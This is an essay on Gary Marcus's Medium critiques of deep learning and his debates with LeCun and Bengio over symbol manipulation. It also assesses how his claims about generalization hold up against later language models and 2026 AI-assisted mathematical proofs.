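# Gary Marcus's Medium essays on the limits of deep learning, 2018–2021

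## What Marcus argued on Medium, and the older argument behind it

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, on their own, will neither explain human thought nor produce general artificial intelligence. Between January 2018 and January 2020 he made that case in a handful of essays on Medium, mostly while arguing with other researchers. He was then a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. According to his Penguin Random House author page, he had also founded and run Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

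The essays are about deep learning, which means training neural networks that have many layers. A neural network is a web of simple units, each holding a number. The input units hold the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later unit multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The output units give the answer, such as "cat". The weights start random, so the first answers are worthless. Back-propagation, the standard training procedure, compares each answer with the correct one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. The image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from about a million pictures.

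Marcus wanted to add symbol manipulation to deep learning. Symbol manipulation means computing with discrete symbols and explicit rules, as algebra, logic and ordinary programs do. In the rule x = y + 2, for example, setting y to 5 gives x = 7. Assigning a value to a placeholder like y is called variable binding. The rule works just as well for a number nobody has ever put into it, and Marcus's argument is mostly about this ability to handle new cases regardless of past experience.

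### The essays

- "In defense of skepticism about deep learning", January 2018. The account of this one is second-hand: it defended a paper that Marcus had posted earlier that month.
- "The deepest problem with deep learning", late 2018. Marcus wrote it after a long Twitter quarrel with Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning and then Facebook's chief AI scientist. A slightly adapted version came out on 5 December as Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018).
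- "Bengio-Marcus AI Debate Post Mortem, Part I: The Deep Learning Pivot", 26 December 2019. It followed a public debate in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's pioneers.
- "A research program is not a set of techniques", 27 December 2019, an answer to Bengio's reply.
- "Deep learning, science, engineering, research, and terminology", 1 January 2020, which appeared a few days after Bengio posted his own definition of deep learning.

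The dates of the last three come from *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, a web page by Montreal.AI, which hosted the debate. Marcus later recalled "a 2018 essay defending some ongoing role for symbol manipulation" in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He didn't give the essay's title, and the description would fit more than one piece he published that year.

The Medium series seems to stop there. Marcus kept writing on the subject in 2020, but for other outlets. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he examined an early large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Marcus and Davis (2020) similarly examined its successor, GPT-3, in MIT Technology Review. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), a long research paper, proposed a hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system that joins neural networks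 with symbolic components.

### Ten complaints about deep learning

The paper behind the essays is *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which Marcus posted on 2 January 2018. It took "a mere 72 hours" to set off the year's first AI quarrel on Twitter, by the count in Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Marcus described deep learning, "as it is primarily used", as a statistical technique for classifying patterns. In a footnote he set aside other uses, including models that generate images. This is a narrow description, and how far the term stretches became a dispute of its own. He then listed ten problems:

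1. Deep learning needs a great deal of data. Tell people that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21, and they can use the word at once. Networks worked best with thousands of examples or more.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. A system that played the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause.
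4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer is not sitting in the text.
5. It is opaque: millions of numbers, none with a label that a person could read.
6. It does not combine well with prior knowledge. One network learned about falling towers from pixels alone, without Newton's laws.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a stable world. Go has fixed rules, and politics and economies do not.
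9. Its answers are not fully trustworthy. One distracting sentence cut the average accuracy of sixteen reading-comprehension models from 75% to 36%.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because success in one set of circumstances guarantees little about the next.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so read strictly, most of the list describes the systems of 2017 and is not a prediction about later ones. But Marcus also offered a diagnosis that applies more broadly. He wrote that many of the ten problems are extensions of a single one: networks do well close to their training data and break down further from it. He saw "no general solution within deep learning" yet, and gave this as the main reason to look for other methods. His most recent evidence was a 2017 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose networks did badly at compositional generalization, which means handling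 new combinations of familiar parts.

### The 1998 argument

The diagnosis was twenty years old by then, and it had a forerunner in a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They pointed out that anyone who can think "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also think "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because both thoughts consist of the same parts in different slots. A network may hold the first sentence as one pattern spread over many units. In that case, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) restates the objection, nothing guarantees that the network can represent the second sentence.

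In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus made a narrower claim that is easier to test. He granted that some network could represent every rule he discussed, but he denied that the popular networks of the day could learn those rules from limited examples, as people do.

The argument starts from the observation that people extend universal rules to arbitrary new cases. Someone who hears the unfamiliar name Dweezil as the subject of a sentence can immediately use it as the object of another. Someone who learns "if glork then frum", and then "glork", concludes "frum". In many of the models Marcus examined, each word or person had its own unit, so a new word meant a unit that had never been active in training. To extend a rule to that word, the network would have to generalize outside its training space. Marcus argued that networks that learn by back-propagation cannot do this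 and therefore cannot explain the human ability.

When each input is a row of binary features, the training space contains every input whose individual feature values all appeared in training, even if that particular combination never did. If the training set is 101 and 011, the input 111 is new but lies inside the space, while 110 lies outside because the third digit was never 0 in training. Generalizing outside the training space, or extrapolation, means giving right answers for inputs with a feature value that never appeared in training.

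Marcus supported the claim about back-propagation with an example small enough to follow by hand. The clearest version is in Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*. A network receives four training pairs:

1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110
0000 → 0000

Given the input 1111, nearly everyone answers 1111, since the rule is obviously to copy the input. The network generally outputs 1110. The four training inputs are all even binary numbers, so they all end in 0, while 1111 is odd.

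The explanation lies in the formula for changing a weight. For the connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, back-propagation computes

change in weight = learning rate × error signal at *j* × activation of *i*

The learning rate is a fixed number that sets the size of the steps. If it is 0.5 and the error signal is 0.1, the weight moves by 0.05 when unit *i* is at 1. When unit *i* is at 0, the weight moves by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0 = 0. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values, and the network learns nothing about what a 1 in that position means. Marcus called this input independence.

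There is a matching problem at the other end. The error signal at an output unit is

(target − output) × output × (1 − output)

and all of these numbers belong to that one unit. The other three output units may have learned to copy perfectly, but their targets and answers do not enter the sum. The fourth unit's target was always 0, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the input. That is output independence. Extra layers between input and output do not help much, because each output unit must still learn its own connections from the last of those layers.

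The original experiments used ten binary digits. When Marcus trained a network on all 1,024 possible patterns, it learned to copy them. When he trained it on only the even numbers, it copied a row of ten 1s as nine 1s and a 0. It still failed when he varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers and the order of the examples. He then taught the network to copy every number, odd ones included, and afterwards taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers. It still did not reverse the odd ones, even though the copying task had already given its last input unit plenty of training. So the network needs training on each new rule at every position, even when all its input units have already been trained on another rule.

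He found the same thing with words. He trained a simple recurrent network, which keeps a trace of earlier words as it processes a sentence, on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". Given "a blicket is a", it did not produce "blicket". By Marcus's analysis, training on 999 words would not have helped the network with the thousandth.

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* left parts of the case informal, but others have since tightened the mathematics. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) contains a stricter version, which uses a transformation that leaves the training data unchanged but breaks the rule "these two items are the same". A learning algorithm that is unaffected by the transformation cannot favor the rule. This result applies to ordinary feedforward networks, in which activation flows only from input to output, regardless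 of how many layers they have.

The claim is solid for the networks it covers, but some networks fall outside it. Marcus himself pointed out that if a single unit holds the whole number as a quantity, one connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number. In *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), a plain single-layer network failed on the odd numbers while a convolutional network succeeded. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. In the *Critical Appraisal*, Marcus accepted that convolution solves one class of such problems but denied that the solution was general.

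The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about networks, at least for the copying task. Marcus based his claim that adults answer "copy" on what he called "informal testing". The task also suits people unusually well. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes a contrasting case, in which the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a digit category. The two do not correspond, so there is no unique "same" to copy. The network's answer of 1110 is not a logical mistake either. The final output was never 1 in training, and Marcus called the answer "a perfectly reasonable induction".

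Better evidence that people extend abstract patterns came from infants. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga na ga", or an ABB pattern. They then played sentences made entirely of new syllables. Without any instruction, the infants looked longer at the lights beside the speaker when a sentence broke the pattern they had heard.

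### Networks that do without symbols, and networks that contain them

Marcus maintained that his argument holds even though some networks escape the limit. He relied on a distinction from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. Eliminative connectionism is the view that neural networks can explain thought without containing anything equivalent to symbols and variables, while implementational connectionism is the view that they can do so by using their units and connections to manipulate symbols. Marcus was attacking only the eliminative view, and hoped his paper would renew interest in the implementational one. He argued that the network with a single unit per number is really a computer's memory register with a copy instruction attached, so its success counts in favour of symbols.

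This is the hardest part of the case to test, because if a network counts as "symbolic" whenever it succeeds, no experiment can count against Marcus. He denied that the argument was circular and proposed a test: two systems are equivalent if they make the same predictions and their internal states correspond step by step. Supporters of the implementational view have to show such a match, while supporters of the eliminative view have to show that none exists. Marcus admitted that the second task is difficult, because nobody can list every possible correspondence and rule each one out. The comparison is manageable for a network with ten hidden units, but by 2018, as Marcus noted, networks had millions or even billions of adjustable numbers.

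### What Marcus wanted, and what one can check

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning, though LeCun accused him of hating it. "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning," Marcus wrote in the *Critical Appraisal*, where he called it "one tool among many" that other techniques must supplement. In Nautilus he called it a terrific tool for "perceptual classification", such as recognizing syllables and objects, but "the wrong tool for the job of cognition writ large". He said symbol manipulation would play a vital role in reasoning about abstract knowledge. His best guess was that some parts of any generally intelligent system would map onto symbolic machinery and others would not.

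Much of this is too broad to test. Some of it is not, and these are the claims from the *Critical Appraisal* and the *Nautilus* version of the 2018 essay that evidence can settle, or at least move:

- Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall".
- The old difficulty with generalizing outside the training examples "hasn't gone away". Marcus applied this even to vision, where a network had mistaken an overturned school bus for a snowplow.
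- Deep learning "currently lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". The schmister is the test case.
- It "has little to offer" on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.
- Complex everyday reasoning is a task for which it "has never shown any facility whatsoever".
- It has "no obvious way of incorporating basic facts like 'dogs have noses'", or of building such facts up into more complex inferences.
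- Hostility to symbol manipulation is "a foundational mistake", because neither symbols nor deep learning will reach general intelligence alone.

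## How LeCun, Dietterich and Bengio answered

The first serious reply to the *Critical Appraisal* came within a day from Thomas Dietterich, a former chair of NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. He posted at least ten tweets against it, and Synced reported the most important ones. Marcus had described deep learning as a technique for classifying patterns. Dietterich answered that it "learns representations as well as mappings", and gave the example of a translation network, which reads a sentence, stores a representation of it in memory, and uses that to generate a sentence in another language. He added that this "works better than anything GOFAI ever produced", meaning good old-fashioned AI, the symbolic programs of earlier decades.

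In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2021 Turing lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explain why representations matter. A network turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. If training gives "Tuesday" and "Thursday" nearly the same vector, most of what the network learns about Tuesday also applies to Thursday, without anyone writing a rule. Many of the networks in Marcus's 1998 paper gave each word its own unit, so they couldn't use this kind of similarity. This answers part of his argument, but incompletely, because the network still needs enough examples of "Thursday" to learn that it resembles "Tuesday".

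Marcus didn't deny that networks form representations. In the essay that Nautilus adapted, he discussed a 2015 talk by Geoffrey Hinton, the third of the field's best-known founders. Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists once wrongly believed in, but he also seemed to be suggesting a way to map structured sets of symbols onto vectors. Marcus replied that this would make symbols "very real causal elements with a very specific implementation". The same reply works against Dietterich, because if the stored representation of a sentence keeps track of who did what to whom, it may be functioning as symbols.

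LeCun wrote that Tom Dietterich was "exactly right". He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, and said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

In supervised learning, people label every example with the correct answer. According to the Turing lecture, a label that picks one of N categories carries on average at most log₂(N) bits of information. With a thousand categories, that is about 10 bits per picture, so a network needs an enormous number of pictures. In self-supervised learning, the training procedure hides part of the data and the network predicts it. If the hidden part is a word in a sentence, that word is the correct answer, and nobody has to label it. LeCun argued that the need for so much labeled data comes from supervised learning, not from deep learning itself.

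LeCun was right about that, and large language models, which learn by predicting text, are the best evidence for it. But his point doesn't affect Marcus's main diagnosis. The 1998 copying task needs no human labels, because each input is its own correct answer, and the network still fails. LeCun's "exactly zero" is also hard to defend, because the paper suggested more unsupervised learning (learning without labels), which LeCun wanted too. Perhaps he meant that Marcus had recommended nothing new.

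Marcus and LeCun had been on good terms until then. They debated at New York University in October 2017, and LeCun agreed beforehand to a list of views they shared. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus writes that the relationship changed, "seemingly for good", on 2 January 2018, the day he posted the paper.

### November 2018: "part of the solution"

The next quarrel began with an interview in which Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to build on deep learning, but that researchers had to extend it to reasoning, learning about causes and exploring the world. Marcus tweeted the interview as a sign that Bengio was moving towards a position Marcus had held since 2012. Dozens of tweets followed, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, and the causality researcher Judea Pearl briefly joined in.

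By Marcus's account, LeCun claimed that Marcus hated deep learning, had seen its value only in the last few days, and had no right to criticize it because he didn't develop algorithms. Marcus called the first two claims false, and his record supports him. In 2012 he had called deep learning "important work, with immediate practical applications", and his own company had used it. To the third claim, he replied that science needs critics and that LeCun had himself criticized other branches of AI. A stronger reply would have been that anyone can rerun the copying experiment, and the result doesn't depend on their profession.

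LeCun stated his position on 26 November, in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. He wrote that deep learning exists and artificial general intelligence doesn't, so "it's quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something". He then repeated his claim that deep learning, "defined as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be "part of the solution".

The gradient, which back-propagation calculates, is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A non-linear function's output isn't just a weighted sum of its inputs, and this allows a network to represent complicated relationships. The definition is very broad and has no reference to labels, classification or any particular arrangement of units.

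Very little of the public quarrel is left after this tweet. Marcus already wanted to keep deep learning as part of the solution, and LeCun agreed that it wasn't yet enough. They still disagreed about what was missing. Marcus thought it was symbol manipulation. He recalled in Noema that LeCun had dismissed his 2018 defense of hybrids as "mostly wrong".

In practice the difference was even smaller. During the same exchange LeCun described CherryPi, his laboratory's program for playing the video game StarCraft, as "largely rule based" with "a bit" of machine learning. Dietterich objected that a StarCraft program is hardly operational code for Facebook. That's fair, but Marcus had a broader point that Facebook, like every software company, runs on ordinary programs, which manipulate symbols. This shows that symbols are useful to engineers, but not that a thinking machine needs them internally.

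Dietterich also repeated his argument that nobody knew where the limits of deep learning were. Marcus conceded that Dietterich was "technically correct", since no formal proof of such limits existed, but pointed to observed failures in reasoning, in language comprehension and on inputs designed to fool a network. Those failures were real, but the field was changing so fast that they were weak evidence about systems ten years later.

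### The Montreal debate

Marcus and Bengio met on 23 December 2019 at Mila, Bengio's research institute. A year later, in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus summed up the question as whether "big data and deep learning alone" are enough for artificial general intelligence. Bengio had written earlier in 2019 that current methods "seem weak" when they must generalize beyond the training distribution, which is close to Marcus's diagnosis. At the meeting, he proposed a research program to fix this problem within deep learning rather than defending the methods of the day.

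Bengio had presented it twelve days earlier in a lecture at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). *A Survey on Neural-symbolic Learning Systems* (2021) describes the lecture, in which he used two terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious thinking, such as recognizing a face, and system 2 is slow, deliberate and sequential thinking, such as planning a route. Bengio wanted to take deep learning from system 1 to system 2. In Montreal he argued that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework", while Marcus thought it unrealistic to expect "a monolithic architecture" to handle abstraction and reasoning. Both quotations come from *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022).

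One part of the program dealt with causes. Bengio's reading list on *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* includes a 2019 paper on learning causal structure from changes in the data. Suppose rain makes pavements wet. The probability of the two together can be written in two ways:

P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = P(wet) × P(rain | wet)

The bar means "given", so P(wet | rain) is the probability of a wet pavement when it rains. Both versions fit the original data equally well. If the season changes and rain becomes more common, rain still wets pavements as reliably as before, so the left-hand version has to relearn only P(rain). The right-hand version has to relearn both parts, because wet pavements are now more common and more often due to rain. The causal version therefore adapts from fewer new examples. The training procedure can measure the speed of adaptation and use it to infer the direction of causation,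 without anyone writing down a causal rule.

Another part used attention, a mechanism for selecting among a network's stored vectors. The network compares a query vector with a key vector attached to each stored item, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. If the weights for two items are 0.95 and 0.05, the network retrieves a blend that is 95% the first item. This is close to looking up a variable by its name, except that matches can be partial, so gradients can improve them. Marcus noticed the resemblance and reported that Bengio had talked in the debate about passing variables by name, a standard technique in symbolic programming.

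After the debate, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning would achieve "the form of symbolic-like computation which humans may actually perform", but by very different means from GOFAI. They would share human limits, such as coping with only a few levels of a structure nested inside itself. They would also learn, handle uncertainty and avoid GOFAI's searches through huge numbers of possibilities.

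Marcus was "quite sympathetic" to Bengio's work on causes and on splitting networks into modules, but he doubted that it would be enough. He guessed that causal learning would need some built-in constraints on how a system represents causes, and that this would probably lead to a hybrid anyway. To settle the bet, he used his older test of whether any of a network's parts correspond to symbol manipulation. Under that test, neural networks and symbols both win if any parts do, so Marcus loses only if none do.

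Accounts differ on how far Bengio and Marcus agreed in their debate. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, found that they agreed on building hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. Yet Marcus wrote in 2022 that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation" in the debate. *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) probably gives the best description, and also covers a discussion between Kahneman and the three deep learning pioneers in early 2020. The participants agreed that new systems should handle abstract concepts and reason soundly, but disagreed about how networks should represent symbols.

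Kahneman's distinction between system 1 and system 2 didn't settle the matter for either side. According to *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020), he said in that discussion that system 2 involves some manipulation of symbols, which fit Marcus's view. But he also said that system 1 "certainly knows language", and language was one of the areas where Marcus thought symbols most necessary. Kahneman later warned that the idea of two systems had been adopted "more than it should have been".

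### What counts as deep learning?

Marcus and Bengio argued over the name "deep learning" from 26 December to 1 January, in Marcus's last three Medium essays and Bengio's two replies. The phrases "deep learning pivot" and "not a set of techniques" in Marcus's titles reflect his complaint that deep learning had been a set of techniques with known weaknesses. Its defenders, he argued, were now using the name for whatever their research might produce, which would mean that no failure could count against deep learning.

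Marcus later said, in an interview in MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, that in the debate Bengio had made being "neurologically based" the only commitment of deep learning. This is an opponent's summary. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton are more specific in their Turing lecture, where they describe deep learning as using many layers of activity vectors as representations and learning the connection strengths by following a gradient.

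A thesis about deep learning in this broad sense can still be refuted, because the definitions leave out some things, such as a hand-written search procedure, which doesn't learn by gradients. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, but a conventional program called Kociemba's algorithm worked out the moves, and the neural network only controlled the fingers. By LeCun's definition the complete system was more than deep learning. If the best AI systems always needed a conventional part like that, the claim that deep learning is enough would be false. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a summary of the feud in the newsletter The Batch, some researchers replied that the robot could have learned to work out the moves too, a prediction that could also turn out wrong.

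LeCun's actual claim in 2018 was much weaker: he said gradient-based learning was "part of the solution." That would be false only if someone built a general intelligence without any gradient-based learning. The problem is that almost nobody, including Marcus, disputed this claim.

Marcus's charge is more convincing where symbolic parts can also learn by gradients. In January 2018 Dietterich had called deep learning "a new style of programming", in which researchers assemble reusable parts, such as memory units, and train them together. By that description, any new part that gradients can train counts as deep learning, even if it binds variables. One example is logic tensor networks, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb describe. A researcher writes a logical statement, such as "all dogs have noses". The system gives it a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training penalizes the network when that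 number is low. Marcus listed this work among his examples of hybrids, but because the network learns the symbolic statement by gradients, it also fits LeCun's definition. An outside reader of Marcus's 2020 paper was puzzled for this reason, and remarked in *Gary Marcus four steps towards robust artificial* that most people would place such systems within the current deep learning paradigm.

The broad definition does protect deep learning from some evidence, but Marcus's idea of a symbol is just as broad, so each side could count the same machine as a success. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also found that Pearl criticized machine learning when he meant deep learning, and that Hinton used "symbolic AI" loosely, to mean old expert systems that could not learn. They proposed a better question: how to compute and learn with symbols, inside or outside a neural network.

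Critics replied that Marcus was attacking a view of deep learning that nobody held. LeCun's remark about supervised learning was one form of this objection, which is partly right. Neither LeCun nor Bengio claimed in 2018 or 2019 that existing networks would reach general intelligence just by getting larger. Marcus's favorite example of such overconfidence was a 2016 statement by Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu. But Ng said only that AI could "probably" automate, now or in the near future, tasks that take a person less than a second of thought, which excludes most reasoning.

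Marcus had better evidence that the field's leaders wanted to get rid of symbols. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in Nature that new paradigms should replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions" with operations on large vectors. Bengio's supposed pivot also looks smaller in light of that article, because in 2019 he still favored vectors, though he now described the goal as "symbolic-like computation".

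### Where LeCun and Bengio stand now

Bengio is still looking for alternatives to just adding data and computing power. In a panel discussion summarized in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, he presented "scientist AI", a proposal for systems designed to be honest and reliable. The proposal is more about trust than about symbols, so it hardly shows that he has come to agree with Marcus.

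LeCun has changed his public role more. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta (formerly Facebook) after 12 years as its chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that his new company, AMI, raised $1 billion to build "world models". He now argues that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. This resembles Marcus's view, but LeCun's reasons are different.

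In a talk in Seoul on 12 October 2026, which 凤凰网 covered in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun said that language had turned out to be easy for machines, unlike the physical world. Language models do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, though a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice.

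The Turing lecture gives the technical side of this argument. A language model chooses the next word from a fixed list, so it can give every candidate a probability. A video can continue in far too many ways to list. One alternative is to train a network to compute a score E(X, Y) for a clip X and a possible continuation Y. The score is low when the two are compatible and high when they aren't, so many different continuations can score low without the network having to list them. A world model in LeCun's sense should learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of an action.

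Marcus also wanted AI systems to have internal models of the world, and in 2022 he called LeCun's plans "remarkably close" to his own. But the two men see nearly opposite weaknesses in current AI. In 2018 Marcus praised deep learning for perception but thought it was the wrong tool for reasoning and language. LeCun thinks that language models are good at code and mathematics and that the physical world is the hard part. He also criticizes language models rather than deep learning as a whole, since he intends to build world models with neural networks too.

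Marcus and LeCun also disagree about the remedy. Marcus said in 2022 that their strongest difference was over how much structure engineers should build in from the start. LeCun hasn't changed his view. The Financial Times headlined its January 2026 interview with him "Intelligence really is about learning", according to Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*. Both men have used self-driving cars as evidence. Marcus concluded in 2020 that a system needs prior knowledge and the ability to reason with it to handle unusual situations on the road. LeCun wants the system to learn most of that knowledge by watching the world.

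## Can neural networks reason and generalize beyond their training data?

Marcus wanted built-in structure because networks kept failing on cases unlike their training data. The experiments he cited were mostly sound, but they tested networks that each did one narrow task. The systems of 2026 are so different that we can conclude little about them from those results, so each of his claims needs newer evidence.

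### Learning a word from its definition

People who learn that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can immediately work out that their parents probably no longer have one. Marcus thought they do this by representing relationships between "algebra-like variables". As evidence that deep learning couldn't do the same, he cited the systems that played board games and Atari games, which needed up to billions of examples.

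Marcus was right that the image classifiers of the time couldn't learn from a definition. They took in pixels and put out one of about a thousand labels, so there was no way to give them one. A large language model can be given a definition in its prompt. When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they tried almost exactly what Marcus had in mind. They told the model that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence. GPT-3 used the word grammatically but misspelled it slightly, writing about people who "screeghed" at each other for several minutes and then went out for ice cream.

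A plausible sentence is weak evidence, because writing one is easier than working out who has a schmister. The AI-generated mathematics of 2026 is a much harder test. A formal proof defines terms and then has to use each one exactly as defined, or the proof checker rejects it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a check of one such proof. It fills 175,187 files, and its main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, mostly definitions and smaller theorems, many of them from an existing library that people wrote. Even so, a system that couldn't learn a term from its definition could hardly have written the rest. The finished files don't show how many failed attempts came first.

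Marcus's 1998 argument doesn't rule out a language model using a new word, such as "schmister", that is defined in its prompt. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) say his result covers networks in which each item has its own fitted numbers, so a new item has none. Language models usually split an unfamiliar word into fragments that appeared in training, and each fragment already has a trained vector. Rocha and colleagues accept that a network can handle new items if it has a separate memory to look them up in. A prompt works much like one, because attention can retrieve the definition from it. The model's weights don't change, so the definition is lost when the conversation ends unless someone supplies it again.

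Marcus put two issues under one heading, "data hungry", and he was right only about the amount of training data. A model can now learn a word from a single sentence, but only after training on thousands of times more text than a child hears. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words.

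### Reading and inference

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested networks that answered questions by highlighting words in a passage. One passage about old quarterbacks mentioned that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and a network correctly picked out his name. Jia and Liang then added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The sentence was irrelevant to the question, but it had similar words in similar places, and it made the network answer incorrectly. Sentences like this caused the drop from 75% to 36%, across sixteen models, that Marcus had cited.

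Marcus concluded that the networks had learned something more superficial than their scores suggested. This is hard to dispute for those sixteen models, because a reader who understood the passage would have ignored the sentence about Jeff Dean.

Language models inherited some of this weakness. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, for example that a few of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the small kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Rocha and colleagues still cited this work in September 2026 as evidence that language models can't truly reason. But the models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested are more than two years old, which is a long time in this field, and the biggest drop was in a small model.

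Newer evidence comes from people using the best models on difficult texts. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her text messages from that night. She found the paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, what guarantees one component of the construction was supposed to provide, and Astra worked them out "by combining claims from all over the paper".

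A model combined claims scattered through a research paper that a leading expert could barely follow. This is very close to the ability Marcus had said was missing. He had complained that reading systems did much worse when they had to combine several sentences.

Similarly, in November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo with his own claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People also took part in the search, so the results can't be credited to the models alone.

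These anecdotes show what strong models can do at their best, but they give little evidence of how often an irrelevant sentence still leads a model to a wrong answer. They do refute the idea that networks can only find answers that are in one place. The system that found the proof was evidently much worse at explaining it. Moshkovitz also complained that the AI-written paper used earlier results without explaining why they applied, and that its citations were often irrelevant.

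### "Invent math and astronomy"

During the Twitter quarrel of November 2018, Marcus offered to eat his proverbial hat or make a large donation to charity if someone showed him "the deep net that can invent math and astronomy," but he didn't say what would count. The Next Web reproduced the offer.

The best candidate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version that needs little mathematics. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,630 primes up to one million, about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit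 of one million.

An equivalent version is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. In August, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the whole problem. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line. By October, an AI proof had shown that no important zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude, in about 17 million lines of code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct.

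In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reports that Marcus also helped spread a claimed refutation, which experts reject. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, urged skeptics in general not to use trivial discrepancies to deny that AI was solving such problems.

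Marcus made better objections in his own post. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and he thought current AI couldn't have produced the proof alone. He is probably right about this proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account: he started the search in a simpler mathematical setting and steered it towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude then made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's failure in August also fits Marcus's view.

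The objection doesn't apply to the other results of that autumn, though. In the October release that included the Unique Games proof, OpenAI published solutions to more than 370 problems. According to Torres's summary of a report in Quanta Magazine, most of them came from a single prompt. A person still chose the problem, but nobody spent months guiding the model.

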